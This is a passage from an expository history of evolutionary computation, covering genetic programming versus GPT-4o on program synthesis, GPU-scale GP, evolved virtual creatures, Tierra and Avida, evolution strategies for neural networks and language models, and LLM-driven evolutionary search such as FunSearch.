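| PushGP, examples | 17 | 5 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, examples | 15 | 5 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, description | 13 | 11 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, both | 18 | 14 | 18 |

(The description-only version received no examples in either condition.)

When both had only examples, PushGP and GPT-4o performed about equally well. Hernandez and colleagues emphasize the number of tasks solved at least once, which favors PushGP because it counts four tasks that PushGP solved in only one of 100 attempts. GPT-4o was far more reliable when it also had a description. On a task called Fuel Cost, PushGP succeeded in 56 of 100 attempts, GPT-4o with examples alone in two, and GPT-4o with both in all 100.

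The two methods also solved different tasks. PushGP found at least one correct program for each of five tasks that GPT-4o never solved, though its advantage was statistically significant for only one of them. Together, PushGP and GPT-4o solved 23 of the 25 tasks.

A fair comparison is hard to define. PushGP tests every candidate against the examples and learns from the result, while GPT-4o had to answer without running its code. But GPT-4o had learned from a huge amount of human-written code, and most of the PSB2 tasks came from public websites. Hernandez and colleagues recommend giving both methods the same information, one answer per attempt and the same total computing, including the language model's training. They met the first two conditions and left the third for future work. Meeting it would require giving GP enormously more computing. They cite a figure of more than 10^23 FLOP for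 training GPT-3, the model from which GitHub's programming assistant Copilot descends.

The GPT-4o results already understate what language models can do. The version tested dates from August 2024, and later models program much better and can also run their code and fix its mistakes. The rough tie on examples alone may well have disappeared. Even in 2024, Sobania and colleagues reported that Copilot solved 20 of the 25 tasks when given their descriptions, up from 15 in their 2022 study. PushGP's total of 17 was the same as Helmuth and Spector's in 2022.

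The results are more useful for judging how far GP has come. More than 30 years after Koza's book, a refined GP system could test over a million candidate programs per run and still solve only five of these short exercises in at least half of its runs. Language models, by contrast, begin with what people have already written about programming. Researchers can also combine the two by having a language model propose the changes in an evolutionary search.

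### Two billion programs on one processor

Increasing the population is still the most obvious way to use more computing power in GP. *Galop* (Hill Roy and Kelly, 2026) describes a system that evolved a population of 2.15 billion programs for 100 generations on a single H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI. All five runs finished, with a median time of 2.23 hours. Koza's thousand-processor cluster could hold ten million programs, though they could be much longer.

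A graphics processor works fastest when groups of 32 threads carry out the same instruction together. The programs in a GP population differ, which makes them hard to run efficiently on this hardware. Galop assigns one program to each group and gives each thread a different test case, so all 32 threads follow the same instructions. Before sending programs to the processor, it also removes instructions that have no effect.

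This arrangement suits formulas better than general software. Galop's programs have at most 50 instructions and cannot contain loops or jumps that depend on the data, because different test cases could then take different paths through the same program and the threads would no longer stay in step. Galop therefore excludes the loops that made sorting hard in Stimpson's tests.

Galop's longest runs each evaluated about 2 × 10^11 programs. Under Stimpson's extrapolation, 40 statements would require about the same number, and 80 statements would require roughly nine billion times as many, which would take Galop more than two million years on one processor. Stimpson's constants were only illustrative, but no plausible correction to them would offset such a large difference.

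Hill Roy and Kelly do not claim that billions of programs make the search better. Whether they do, and on which problems, "remains an open question" in their view. Their tests on smaller populations suggest some reason for doubt. On one formula, Galop succeeded in 28% of runs with 10,000 programs and 44% with 100,000. Ten separate runs with 10,000 programs each would use about the same number of evaluations, and the chance that at least one succeeded would be

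1 − 0.72^10 ≈ 96%.

For EvoGP, a rival system, the success rate was 7% with the small population and 12% with the large one, and at least one of ten small runs would succeed about 52% of the time. On this problem, splitting the computing among independent runs would have worked much better than enlarging the population. Results may differ on other problems, and a large population may need more than 100 generations to be of benefit.

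Galop was faster than EvoGP in 27 of 28 timing tests, by a factor of up to 13.6. But in 22 comparisons with equal populations, EvoGP found significantly better formulas in 11 and Galop in three, with no clear difference in the other eight. EvoGP evolves trees and Galop evolves sequences of instructions, so how they represent programs may have mattered more than speed.

### Why formulas suit GP better

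All of these tests used symbolic regression, which avoids much of what makes general programming hard for GP. A useful formula may have only a few operations and needs no loops. A formula that is partly right usually gives answers that are partly right, so selection can favor it over worse ones. Scoring a candidate takes only arithmetic, as it did for McConaghy and Gielen's circuit formulas.

With faster hardware, the smallest of these problems now take very little time. At the speed Hill Roy and Kelly measured for small populations, Galop would take about 0.02 seconds to complete the 5.6 million program executions that Koza's GP needed for x⁴ + x³ + x² + x. On the easiest of six standard test formulas, both Galop and EvoGP succeeded in 99% of runs with 10,000 programs. With 100,000 programs, Galop's typical run found an essentially exact answer for four of the six.

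Hill Roy and Kelly gave both systems functions that could express all six formulas exactly. With real data, researchers can rarely be sure of this. The tests also compared GP systems only with each other, so they do not show whether GP is better than other ways of fitting data. McConaghy and Gielen's comparison on circuit data is better evidence on that point, but it dates from 2005. The task in *AutoNumerics-Zero*, the 2026 Humies winner, had the same advantages, because the programs are short and a computer can measure each one's error exactly.

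## Simulated creatures and digital organisms

In the work described so far, people set a task and the computer searched for a solution. Some researchers have instead tried to reproduce on a computer how living things became more complex without being set a task, by evolving whole bodies or self-copying programs with as little direction as possible. If such systems lacked only computing power, their creatures should have kept getting more complex as computers got faster.

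### Sims's swimmers and walkers

In 1994 Karl Sims, of the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, evolved creatures made of jointed blocks in a simulated three-dimensional world. He evolved each creature's body and controller together from a single description, whereas earlier projects had evolved controllers for bodies that a person designed.

The description was a graph, a set of nodes with arrows between them. Each node specified one block, including its size and the type of joint that attached it to its neighbor. An arrow gave the position, angle and scale of the next block. An arrow that led back to its own node produced a chain of similar segments, and two arrows to the same node produced a pair of matching limbs.

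Each node contained a smaller graph that described part of the nervous system. This graph connected sensors for joint angle, contact and light to simple processing units that drove the joint. The units could add, compare, store values or oscillate. When the computer copied a block, it also copied the circuitry, so a swimmer with four flippers had four similar controllers, and a single mutation could alter them all.

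A typical population had 300 creatures. The computer simulated each one for perhaps ten seconds of virtual time and scored it on a behavior, such as swimming speed. The best fifth survived and produced the rest of the next generation by mutation, crossover or grafting part of one graph onto another. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on 32 processors of a Connection Machine CM-5, a parallel supercomputer.

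Separate runs produced very different creatures. Some swimmers paddled with flippers and others wound through the water like snakes. On land, some crawled like inchworms, some hopped, and some rocked forward by wagging a limb in the air. Others evolved to follow a light. *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (Sims, 1994) describes a second project in which creatures competed, so the standard for success could rise as their opponents improved. The video on Sims's page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* shows them competing for control of a green cube.

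### Faster computers, creatures of similar size

By 1999 an ordinary PC could repeat Sims's experiment. Taylor and Massey rebuilt his system on PCs that mostly ran at 400 megahertz (*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, 2001). With the same population size and 50 to 100 generations, a run took four to eight hours on one machine. Eight hours at 400 megahertz is about 0.012 petacycles, so Koza's thousand-processor cluster could have done roughly 2,600 such runs a day.

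The creatures were much like Sims's, with many snake-like swimmers and a few kinds of crawler. Taylor and Massey's main difficulty was scoring them. When they rewarded the distance a creature's center of mass moved, some creatures gave one push and drifted to a halt. Others started folded up and unfolded in one direction, which also moved the center of mass. Once such a trick had spread, the population often stopped improving. A more detailed score could rule out each trick, but Taylor and Massey had hoped to specify only the general behavior they wanted.

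Larger computers did not lead to much larger creatures in the following years either. *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines* (Cheney, Bongard and colleagues, 2017) notes that the creatures in Sims's illustrations averaged about six segments, and that surveys of later evolved robots found no significant increase in size or complexity. According to *Increasing Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures with the ESP Method* (2015), many of Sims's original behaviors had become the field's benchmarks.

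The number of segments is an imperfect measure because researchers often limited it. Sims discarded creatures with too many parts, and Taylor and Massey usually set a maximum of between four and ten. But anyone with a faster computer could have raised the limit. Researchers also tried better search algorithms, better ways of encoding bodies and more demanding environments, but Cheney and colleagues found that none of the resulting work had obviously surpassed Sims's in complexity and scale.

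Their own explanation is that a body and its controller become too specialized for each other. Suppose a four-legged robot evolves longer legs, which could let it take longer strides. Its controller still applies the force that suited the old legs, so the robot stumbles and selection removes it before the controller can adapt. The longer legs help only with a new controller, and the same need for changes to occur together makes loops hard to evolve.

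Cheney and colleagues tested a remedy on simulated robots made of soft cubes. Under their rule, one robot could eliminate another only if it performed better and its controller had had no more time to adapt to its body. Over 30 runs, the best robots traveled 32.0 cube-lengths on average, compared with 21.7 under ordinary selection. Both methods used a population of 50 for 5,000 generations, so the 47% improvement came from the selection rule, not from testing more robots.

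### Tierra and Avida

Sims and his successors still chose what to reward, but the biologist Thomas Ray removed the explicit score in Tierra, a system he described in 1991. Its organisms are short programs that copy themselves in a computer's memory and compete for the processor time to do so. Random copying errors supply the mutations. A program that reproduces faster leaves more descendants, so nobody has to define fitness. Some programs became parasites, which lacked complete copying code and used a neighbor's.

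This competition produced variety, but not a steady rise in complexity. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* gives two estimates of complexity for each of 26 Tierra organisms. None scores more than slightly higher than the original hand-written program of 80 instructions, and the longest, at 397 instructions, scores about half as high as the original. Fast copying is an advantage in Tierra, and shorter programs take less time to copy.

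In Avida, a later system, each organism is a program that runs on its own virtual processor. It receives processor time in proportion to its length, which removes much of the advantage of being short. An organism gets extra time if it reads in numbers, performs a logic function on them and outputs the correct result, and this lets it copy itself sooner.

### The 2003 experiment on intermediate rewards

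Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida to study how evolution can produce a feature that depends on many parts. They focused on EQU ("equals"), a function that compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The only logic instruction available was "nand", which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. EQU requires at least five nands, more than any other function in the experiment, and the shortest program they could write for it had 19 instructions.

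Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but perform no logic functions. In the main experiment, nine functions earned extra processor time, and the reward doubled with each additional nand a function required. The simplest functions doubled an organism's processor time, and EQU multiplied it by 32. Each population evolved for about 15,900 generations, measured at the original program's rate of reproduction. In other experiments, the researchers removed some or all of the rewards for simpler functions.

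| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tested more programs, an average of 21.5 million each against 12.2 million in the main experiment. Their programs tended to be shorter and to reproduce faster. The main experiment produced 23 successes from about 610 million programs. At the same rate, the 1.08 billion programs in the EQU-only experiment would have produced about 40.

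At this scale, intermediate rewards mattered more than the number of programs tested. The experiment does not show how much extra computing would have replaced them. Fifty failures are statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 6% per population, but also with a rate too low for any computer to make up for.

The researchers traced one successful population in detail to see how the simpler functions helped. The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, 35 of which were essential to EQU. Simpler functions also used 22 of those 35, so selection had favored much of the necessary code before EQU appeared.

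One mutation in this population destroyed the NAND function and cut the program's fitness by more than half, but EQU appeared with the next mutation. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. The same kind of dependence occurred in three of the 23 successful populations. A hill-climbing algorithm that never accepts a lower score could not have reached EQU by these routes.

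Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful steps toward EQU. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps. That is a good answer in biology, where the question is whether complex features can arise this way. People using the method to build AI, however, would still have to find abilities that lead toward the goal and give each a suitable reward. They may not need to find them all, since withdrawing one or two rewards reduced the success rate only slightly. But the rewards in Avida covered a small family of nine functions that people already understood, and a program that could perform them all could improve further only by reproducing more efficiently.

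### Why complexity levels off

Open-ended evolution keeps producing new kinds of organisms instead of settling into a stable state. Some definitions also require the most complex organisms to keep getting more complex. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that researchers still do not fully agree on a definition. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) states that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity.

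One explanation for the plateau in Tierra and Avida, given in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, is that programs quickly adapt to a fairly simple environment and exhaust its possibilities. Rewarding more functions raises the plateau, but a person has to keep adding them.

Nature seems to avoid this limit partly because organisms create opportunities for each other. A new plant feeds an insect, which feeds a bird. A simulation with few ways for organisms to interact has few such niches, so it provides little reason for new species to arise or for old ones to keep changing. Artificial life researchers have therefore proposed that open-ended evolution requires ecological interactions. Another proposal is that simulations need transitions like the one from single cells to multicellular bodies, in which separate organisms combine into a larger one that reproduces as a unit.

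The third explanation is scale. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) reports that the computing power needed for simulation had limited physically realistic worlds without a set fitness function to a couple of hundred creatures, and that these worlds had produced fairly restricted results. A population that small cannot contain many species with enough members each to survive. The other two remedies may also require greater scale, since a richer environment takes more computing power to simulate and a multicellular organism is itself a population of cells.

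### Tests of scale

*Trust, but Verify* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues, 2026) argues that a lack of computing power has significantly constrained such experiments. It draws a parallel with neural networks, which became prominent as their size, training data and computing power grew. It also notes that the living world has an estimated 5 × 10³⁰ cells.

They cite a study of Geb, a simulated world whose inhabitants have evolved neural networks and can fight, flee, follow and mimic each other. Geb has no preset fitness score, and it passed a statistical test for open-ended evolution that compares a population with a copy in which survival is random. In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon (2019) varied the size of the world and the maximum number of neurons per individual. He measured complexity by counting the different genes active in an individual's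 neural development.

Raising either limit alone eventually stopped increasing maximum complexity. When Channon raised both together, it continued to grow across the range he tested, in runs that lasted years and included billions of births. This supports the view that a lack of computing power had limited Geb. But complexity rose only with the logarithm of the limits, so each doubling of both added about the same amount. If the computing required grows with the product of the two limits, a 13,900-fold increase, the same as Koza's, would allow only about seven doublings of both.

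Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, used modern hardware to test the effects of scale. Their agents had to gather water, energy and biomass to survive and reproduce, and received no other reward. Each had its own small neural network, which it passed to its offspring with random changes. The worlds ranged from 64 by 64 squares to 1,024 by 1,024. The larger experiments had more than 60,000 agents, compared with at most 128 and 256 in two similar earlier systems. A run in the largest world took about ten hours on a single H100 graphics processor.

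Some behaviors appeared only in large enough worlds, and larger worlds made behavior more consistent. For example, agents with a compass evolved to make long trips inland to gather resources, but did so less reliably in small worlds. Agents without a compass were much less effective at this, so the sensors that people provided mattered as well as scale. Because the starting population grew in proportion to the area, the effect of more agents is hard to separate from that of more space. The results show that a small world can prevent useful behavior from evolving, but not that complexity keeps growing. The agents also had no memory and a fixed set of actions.

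Moreno and colleagues ran a far larger population on a Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine, a single chip with about 880,000 processors. It ran 226 million agents for five million generations in about ten minutes, producing more than 10¹⁵ births, roughly 20 million times as many as in one of Lenski's populations. However, these were dummy agents for testing a way to record ancestry, so the run demonstrated speed but could not have produced complex behavior.

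The chip also shows why larger populations can mean simpler individuals. Each processor has 48 kilobytes of memory and held about 256 agents, which leaves less than 200 bytes per agent. Bejjani's agents each have a neural network of about 20 to 50 kilobytes, so a processor could hold at most two of the smallest and none of the largest.

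## Evolving the weights of neural networks

A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next. The agents in Bejjani's simulated worlds inherited their weights with random changes and had no task beyond survival. When a task has a score, an evolution strategy can adjust the weights more directly. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed this method in the 1960s and 1970s to tune lists of numbers. It is the best example in this history of an old evolutionary method that improved markedly once it had enough computing power.

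### One update, with numbers

Rechenberg's original version compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better of the two, much like hill climbing. The version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used at OpenAI never picks a winner. At each step, the computer does three things:

1. It makes n copies of the current weights θ and adds noise σεᵢ to each copy. Here εᵢ is a list of random numbers, one per weight, and σ sets the size of the noise.
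2. It runs each copy on the task to get a score Fᵢ.
3. It averages the noise, weighted by the scores, and moves the weights in that direction:

θ(new) = θ + α × (1 ÷ nσ) × Σ Fᵢεᵢ

The constant α sets the length of the step. High-scoring copies pull the weights toward their own noise more strongly than low-scoring copies do.

Take a model with two weights, both now equal to 1, and a score of 10 − (w₁ − 3)² − (w₂ − 2)². The current score is 5, and the best weights would be 3 and 2. The search uses only the scores, not the formula. With σ = 0.1 and four copies, one step looks like this:

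| Noise ε | Weights tried | Score F | F × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 1.1, 1.1 | 5.58 | (5.58, 5.58) |
| (−1, −1) | 0.9, 0.9 | 4.38 | (−4.38, −4.38) |
| (+1, −1) | 1.1, 0.9 | 5.18 | (5.18, −5.18) |
| (−1, +1) | 0.9, 1.1 | 4.78 | (−4.78, 4.78) |
| Sum | | | (1.60, 0.80) |

Dividing the sum by nσ, which is 0.4, gives (4, 2). With α = 0.1, the weights move to 1.4 and 1.2, where the score is 6.8, higher than any of the four copies scored.

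The pair (4, 2) is also the gradient, the slope of the score with respect to each weight at the starting point. The estimate is exact here only because the four noise lists balance perfectly. Random noise gives a rougher estimate, which improves with more copies.

### What a gradient costs

Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, finds the gradient by calculus. The computer runs the network forward, then works backward from the result through each layer to find the derivative for every weight. According to Salimans and colleagues, skipping this backward pass saves about two thirds of the computation. Finding all the derivatives therefore takes about as much computation as running the network forward three times, whether it has a thousand weights or a billion.

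An evolution strategy gets only one number from each evaluation. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate the resulting error for the case where the score changes in a straight line near the current weights and the computer tries each random direction both forward and backward:

average squared error ÷ squared length of the gradient = (d + 1) ÷ N

Here d is the number of weights and N is the number of random directions. With a million weights, it takes about a million directions, or two million evaluations, to reduce the error to the size of the gradient.

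The number of weights can overstate how hard a large network is to evolve. Salimans and colleagues argue that the difficulty depends on the problem's effective dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which changing the weights affects the score. For example, giving a simple prediction model every input twice doubles its weights without making the problem harder. If only a thousand directions matter in a network with a million weights, noise in the others does little harm to the score, and a thousand is the better number to use in the formula. When Salimans and colleagues tested networks on Atari video games, larger ones did slightly better on average than smaller ones.

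Backpropagation also needs a score it can differentiate. A video game's score is not differentiable because it depends on discrete moves and the game's rules. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error using rewards, often estimates a gradient by trying random actions and making the successful ones more likely. On such tasks, the alternative to an evolution strategy is another noisy estimate of the gradient, not an exact one.

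Evolution strategies have an advantage over reinforcement learning in long tasks with delayed rewards. Reinforcement learning adds randomness at every action, so the variance of its simplest estimates of how to change the weights grows with the number of actions. An evolution strategy adds randomness only once, to the weights. Reinforcement learning can reduce the variance by counting distant rewards less, but this biases the estimates if actions have lasting effects.

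### Ten minutes on 1,440 processor cores

Salimans and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Sending long lists of random numbers between processors would have been slow, so they had every processor generate the same numbers from shared seeds and send the others only its scores.

| Task | Evolution strategy | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching a simulated humanoid to walk | 10 minutes on 1,440 cores; 11 hours on 18 cores | About a day |
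| 51 Atari games | About 1 hour per game on 720 processors; 1 billion frames | A3C: 1 day; 320 million frames |
| Six simpler robot tasks | 0.3 to 7.9 times as much data as TRPO to match its final performance | TRPO: 5 million time steps |

The evolution strategy beat A3C, a leading reinforcement learning algorithm of the time, on 23 Atari games and did worse on 28. It usually needed three to ten times as much game data to match A3C's final performance, but about the same amount of neural network computation, because it skipped backpropagation. Using more processors shortened training but did not reduce the amount of game data needed.

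The humanoid run took 240 core-hours, or about two petacycles if the cores ran at 2.5 gigahertz. In 2000, Koza's thousand-processor cluster could run 30 petacycles a day. A modern cycle does much more work, but even if it did thirty times as much, the old cluster could have finished the run in a little over two days. This rough estimate suggests that AI lacked something besides raw speed.

The method also required changes to the networks, without which it was unreliable. In some Atari games, randomly perturbed networks took the same action whatever was on the screen, which gave the search little useful information. The group solved this with virtual batch normalization, a technique published in 2016 that rescales the signals inside a network using a fixed set of reference inputs. It made the networks more sensitive to small changes in the image.

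### A genetic algorithm with four million weights

Because an evolution strategy approximates a gradient, its success did not show whether mutation and selection alone could train a large network. Later the same year, a group at Uber AI Labs tested this by evolving networks with more than four million weights to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017, *Deep Neuroevolution*). Their genetic algorithm kept 1,000 networks, chose parents at random from the best of them, and added random noise to their weights to make the next generation. It copied the best network unchanged and used no crossover.

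Each run lasted a billion frames, which took about an hour on 720 processor cores or four hours on one powerful desktop computer. A3C took about four days, and DQN, another reinforcement learning algorithm, took seven to ten days for 200 million frames. The results for five of the 13 games show how much the ranking varied:

| Game | DQN | A3C | Evolution strategy | Random search | Genetic algorithm | Genetic algorithm, six times longer |
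|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 | 6,220 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 | 1,422 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 1,099 | 3,790 | 11,254 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 503 | 798 | 850 |
| Assault | 4,280 | 5,475 | 1,674 | 649 | 714 | 814 |

(The A3C scores come from a different test, which started games from positions that human players had reached.)

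With a billion frames, the genetic algorithm had the best score on three games. DQN and the evolution strategy also led on three games each, and A3C led on four. Such and colleagues concluded that "old, simple algorithms plus modern amounts of computation can perform amazingly well".

Their own random search, which generated networks without any selection and used about as many frames as the genetic algorithm, makes this less impressive. Random search still beat DQN on three games, the evolution strategy on three and A3C on six, so some of the games were easier than they had seemed. Selection helped, since the genetic algorithm did better than random search on all 13 games, and the difference was statistically significant on nine.

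More computing helped much more on some tasks than on others. Running the genetic algorithm six times longer nearly tripled its score on Kangaroo but raised it by only 7% on Seaquest and 14% on Assault, where it stayed below a sixth of the best score. On the walking humanoid, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as the evolution strategy and performed slightly worse.

It also got stuck in a maze where moving closer to the goal led into a dead end. DQN and the evolution strategy failed there too. The group solved the maze with the same kind of network by rewarding new behavior instead of progress toward the goal.

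### Fine-tuning language models with 30 copies

Evolution strategies returned in 2025 as a way to train large language models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted every weight in models with up to eight billion weights, using only 30 noisy copies of the model per step. Other researchers were instead using language models to propose changes to programs.

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. The evolution strategy did better than two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, on all seven models, with the same number of training evaluations for each method. On a Qwen model with three billion weights, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 60.5% with the evolution strategy, compared with 32.5% for the better of the two GRPO settings and 20.1% for PPO.

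A group at Berkeley used the same evolution strategy code and got a different ranking. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons, usually by three or four percentage points or less. Two of the models they trained on Countdown also appear in the earlier study:

| Model | Study | GRPO accuracy | Evolution strategy accuracy |
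|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 37.6% | 15.2% |

The evolution strategy did at least roughly as well in the second study as in the first, but GRPO did far better than it had in the first. The evolution strategy's original advantage may therefore reflect a weak GRPO baseline, although the training setups also differed. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in the GRPO software, the settings or the method of evaluation may be the cause. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), a third comparison, reports that the two approaches reach similar accuracy but change the weights differently.

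### Why so few copies can be enough

The error formula implies that 30 copies should be far too few for billions of weights. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory as Qiu, splits each step into a useful part along the gradient and a sideways part. In a simplified model, the sideways part is longer by a factor of √((d − 1) ÷ N), or about 15,000 for seven billion weights (d) and 30 copies (N).

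They also found that for most of a training run, all 30 copies could score worse than the current model while the model kept improving. In the two-weight example, if σ is 4 instead of 0.1, the four copies score −3, −51, −19 and −35, all below the starting score of 5. The weighted average is still (4, 2), because the differences between the scores still indicate the right direction. In a network with many weights, random noise lists have nearly the same overall magnitude, so they tend to do similar damage and the differences remain informative.

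Averaging also did better than following the best of the 30 copies. This separates the method from GP, which needs some candidates to be good enough to serve as parents. The same effect appeared in a network with 60,000 weights that learned to recognize handwritten digits from a random start, so the effect does not depend on earlier training.

The sideways movement may still do harm, because a direction that does not affect the Countdown score may affect performance on other tasks. Abdi and colleagues tracked a Qwen model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, during Countdown training. Accuracy fell by about 10% from its peak under the evolution strategy and stayed stable under GRPO. The evolution strategy had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. The test covered only one model and one older skill. When Qiu and colleagues trained a larger model to give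 short answers, the evolution strategy kept its output closer to the original model's than GRPO did.

### How much the starting weights contribute

All these language models had already been trained by backpropagation on huge amounts of text, so the evolution strategy improved a skill in a network that could already read the question and do some arithmetic.

Starting from a pretrained model may make the search much easier. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that weights that do better on particular tasks are rare near those of small models but common near those of large, well-trained ones. Its method, which samples random changes to the weights, keeps the best resulting models and combines their answers by vote, was competitive with PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies. In a partial check of the first finding, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) found such improvements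 on grade-school math problems in 12 of 18 models.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but disputed the explanation. They added a random bias to the model's outputs without changing its weights, and this worked at least as well on most reasoning tasks. They attribute the gains to varied answers, selection and voting. On either account, most of the ability comes from the trained model.

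### Training from scratch with a million copies

Training a language model from scratch without gradients is a stricter test, and it takes far larger populations. The obstacle was partly memory, because every copy of the model needs its own noise for each weight, and a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. Graphics processors spend most of their time moving these numbers instead of calculating.

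*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that reduces the memory and computation needed to test many noisy copies of a network. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, it builds each copy's noise by multiplying a column of 4,096 random numbers by a row of 4,096, so it stores only 8,192 numbers per copy. All the copies share the calculation with the original weights, and each adds a small correction. For models with a billion weights and large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster. Each copy's noise has a very restricted pattern, but the average over many copies does not. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that for a layer this size, the restriction adds only 0.098% to the variance of the estimate.

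EGGROLL was competitive with GRPO for fine-tuning. With an RWKV model on Countdown, EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy and GRPO reached 23%, given the same hardware and time. RWKV uses little memory per answer, which leaves room for many copies. On the more common transformer design, the two methods performed about equally well.

Sarkar and colleagues then evolved a small language model from random weights, using only whole-number arithmetic, which is awkward for backpropagation. With a population of 1,048,576 copies, its prediction error was 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of similar dimensions that they trained with basic backpropagation. The two models had different designs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. Evolving the model also took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

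That disadvantage is the clearest measure of the obstacle that computing power did not remove. Parallel processors cut the waiting time, and EGGROLL made huge populations practical, but an evaluation still yields one score, while backpropagation yields a derivative for every weight. Better algorithms can narrow the gap. Kaya and Hashemi changed how EGGROLL compares its copies, so that each direction needs one evaluation instead of two. With the same training time, the accuracy of a model with eight billion weights rose by 14.1 percentage points on grade-school math.

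Evolution strategies could use the extra computing power because a small change to a network's weights often changes its score only slightly. Stimpson's search for ten numbers close to zero benefited from the same property, which his sorting programs lacked. Both the networks and the techniques that made them responsive to small changes came from deep learning.

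## Evolutionary search with a language model proposing the changes

A program, unlike a neural network, often breaks after a small random change. Since 2022, researchers have used language models to write the changes, while keeping genetic programming's population, selection and automatic scoring. A model trained on human code can make several changes that work together, so the number of trials doesn't have to grow exponentially with the number of statements that need correcting.

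### Five errors in one edit

Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of change directly in *Evolution through Large Models*. They used a diff model, a language model trained on edits that programmers had saved on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Each training example combined a file, the programmer's short message about the edit, and the edit itself. The model learned to predict the edit from the file and the message.

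The test program added four input bits and took the remainder after dividing by 2, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. The researchers introduced up to five errors. The first four each misnamed one of the inputs, and the fifth changed the 2 to a 3. In each trial, a single mutation had to fix every error.

The success rate of GP's random mutation fell exponentially as the number of errors rose, and none of 100,000 trials fixed all five. The diff model, with only 300 million weights, could fix all five. Its success rate dropped only with the fifth error, which was a different kind of mistake. Random mutation has to fix each wrong name separately, whereas programmers who correct one usually correct the others in the same edit.

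The test favored the model because GP could not use the instruction "Fixed bugs" or the code comment explaining what the function should do. The GP mutation was also simple, replacing individual nodes, though that suited these errors. Each trial was a single step, whereas selection in a full GP run can keep partial repairs, so the test does not show how far a full run would fall behind.

Lehman and colleagues also ran a full evolutionary search, in which the diff model started from simple hand-written programs and evolved Python code describing two-dimensional walking robots made of joints and muscles. The search used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best candidate in each of many categories instead of the best overall. It produced hundreds of thousands of programs for working robots, although the diff model had seen no such robots in training. They then trained a second model on these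 programs, and that model learned to design walkers itself.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

In 2023 Google DeepMind applied the idea to open problems in mathematics. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe their system, FunSearch, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. They used it on the cap set problem, which concerns lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. The goal is to choose as many lists as possible without including three that add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 2, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are a valid choice. The list (2,2) can't be added, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3).

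The researchers wrote most of the program. This skeleton goes through the lists in order of priority and adds each one that does not break the rule. FunSearch evolved only the short function that assigns the priorities. For n = 8 there are 6,561 lists, and taking them in numerical order gives a valid set of 256, so the search starts with a working solution and a score it can raise.

One cycle has five steps:

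1. Database. The computer keeps correct programs in several separate populations, or islands, much as Koza and Andre did on their transputers. It picks an island and draws two programs from it, favoring high scores and short code.
2. Prompt. It arranges the two functions in order of score, labels them version 0 and version 1, and adds the first line of an unwritten version 2.
3. Proposal. A language model writes version 2. Since it can draw on both earlier versions, this step does the work of crossover as well as mutation.
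4. Evaluation. The computer runs the new function inside the skeleton and counts the lists in the resulting set. It throws out programs that crash, run too long or produce an invalid set.
5. Selection. The remaining programs go into the database. From time to time the computer empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each one from a copy of a top program on a surviving island.

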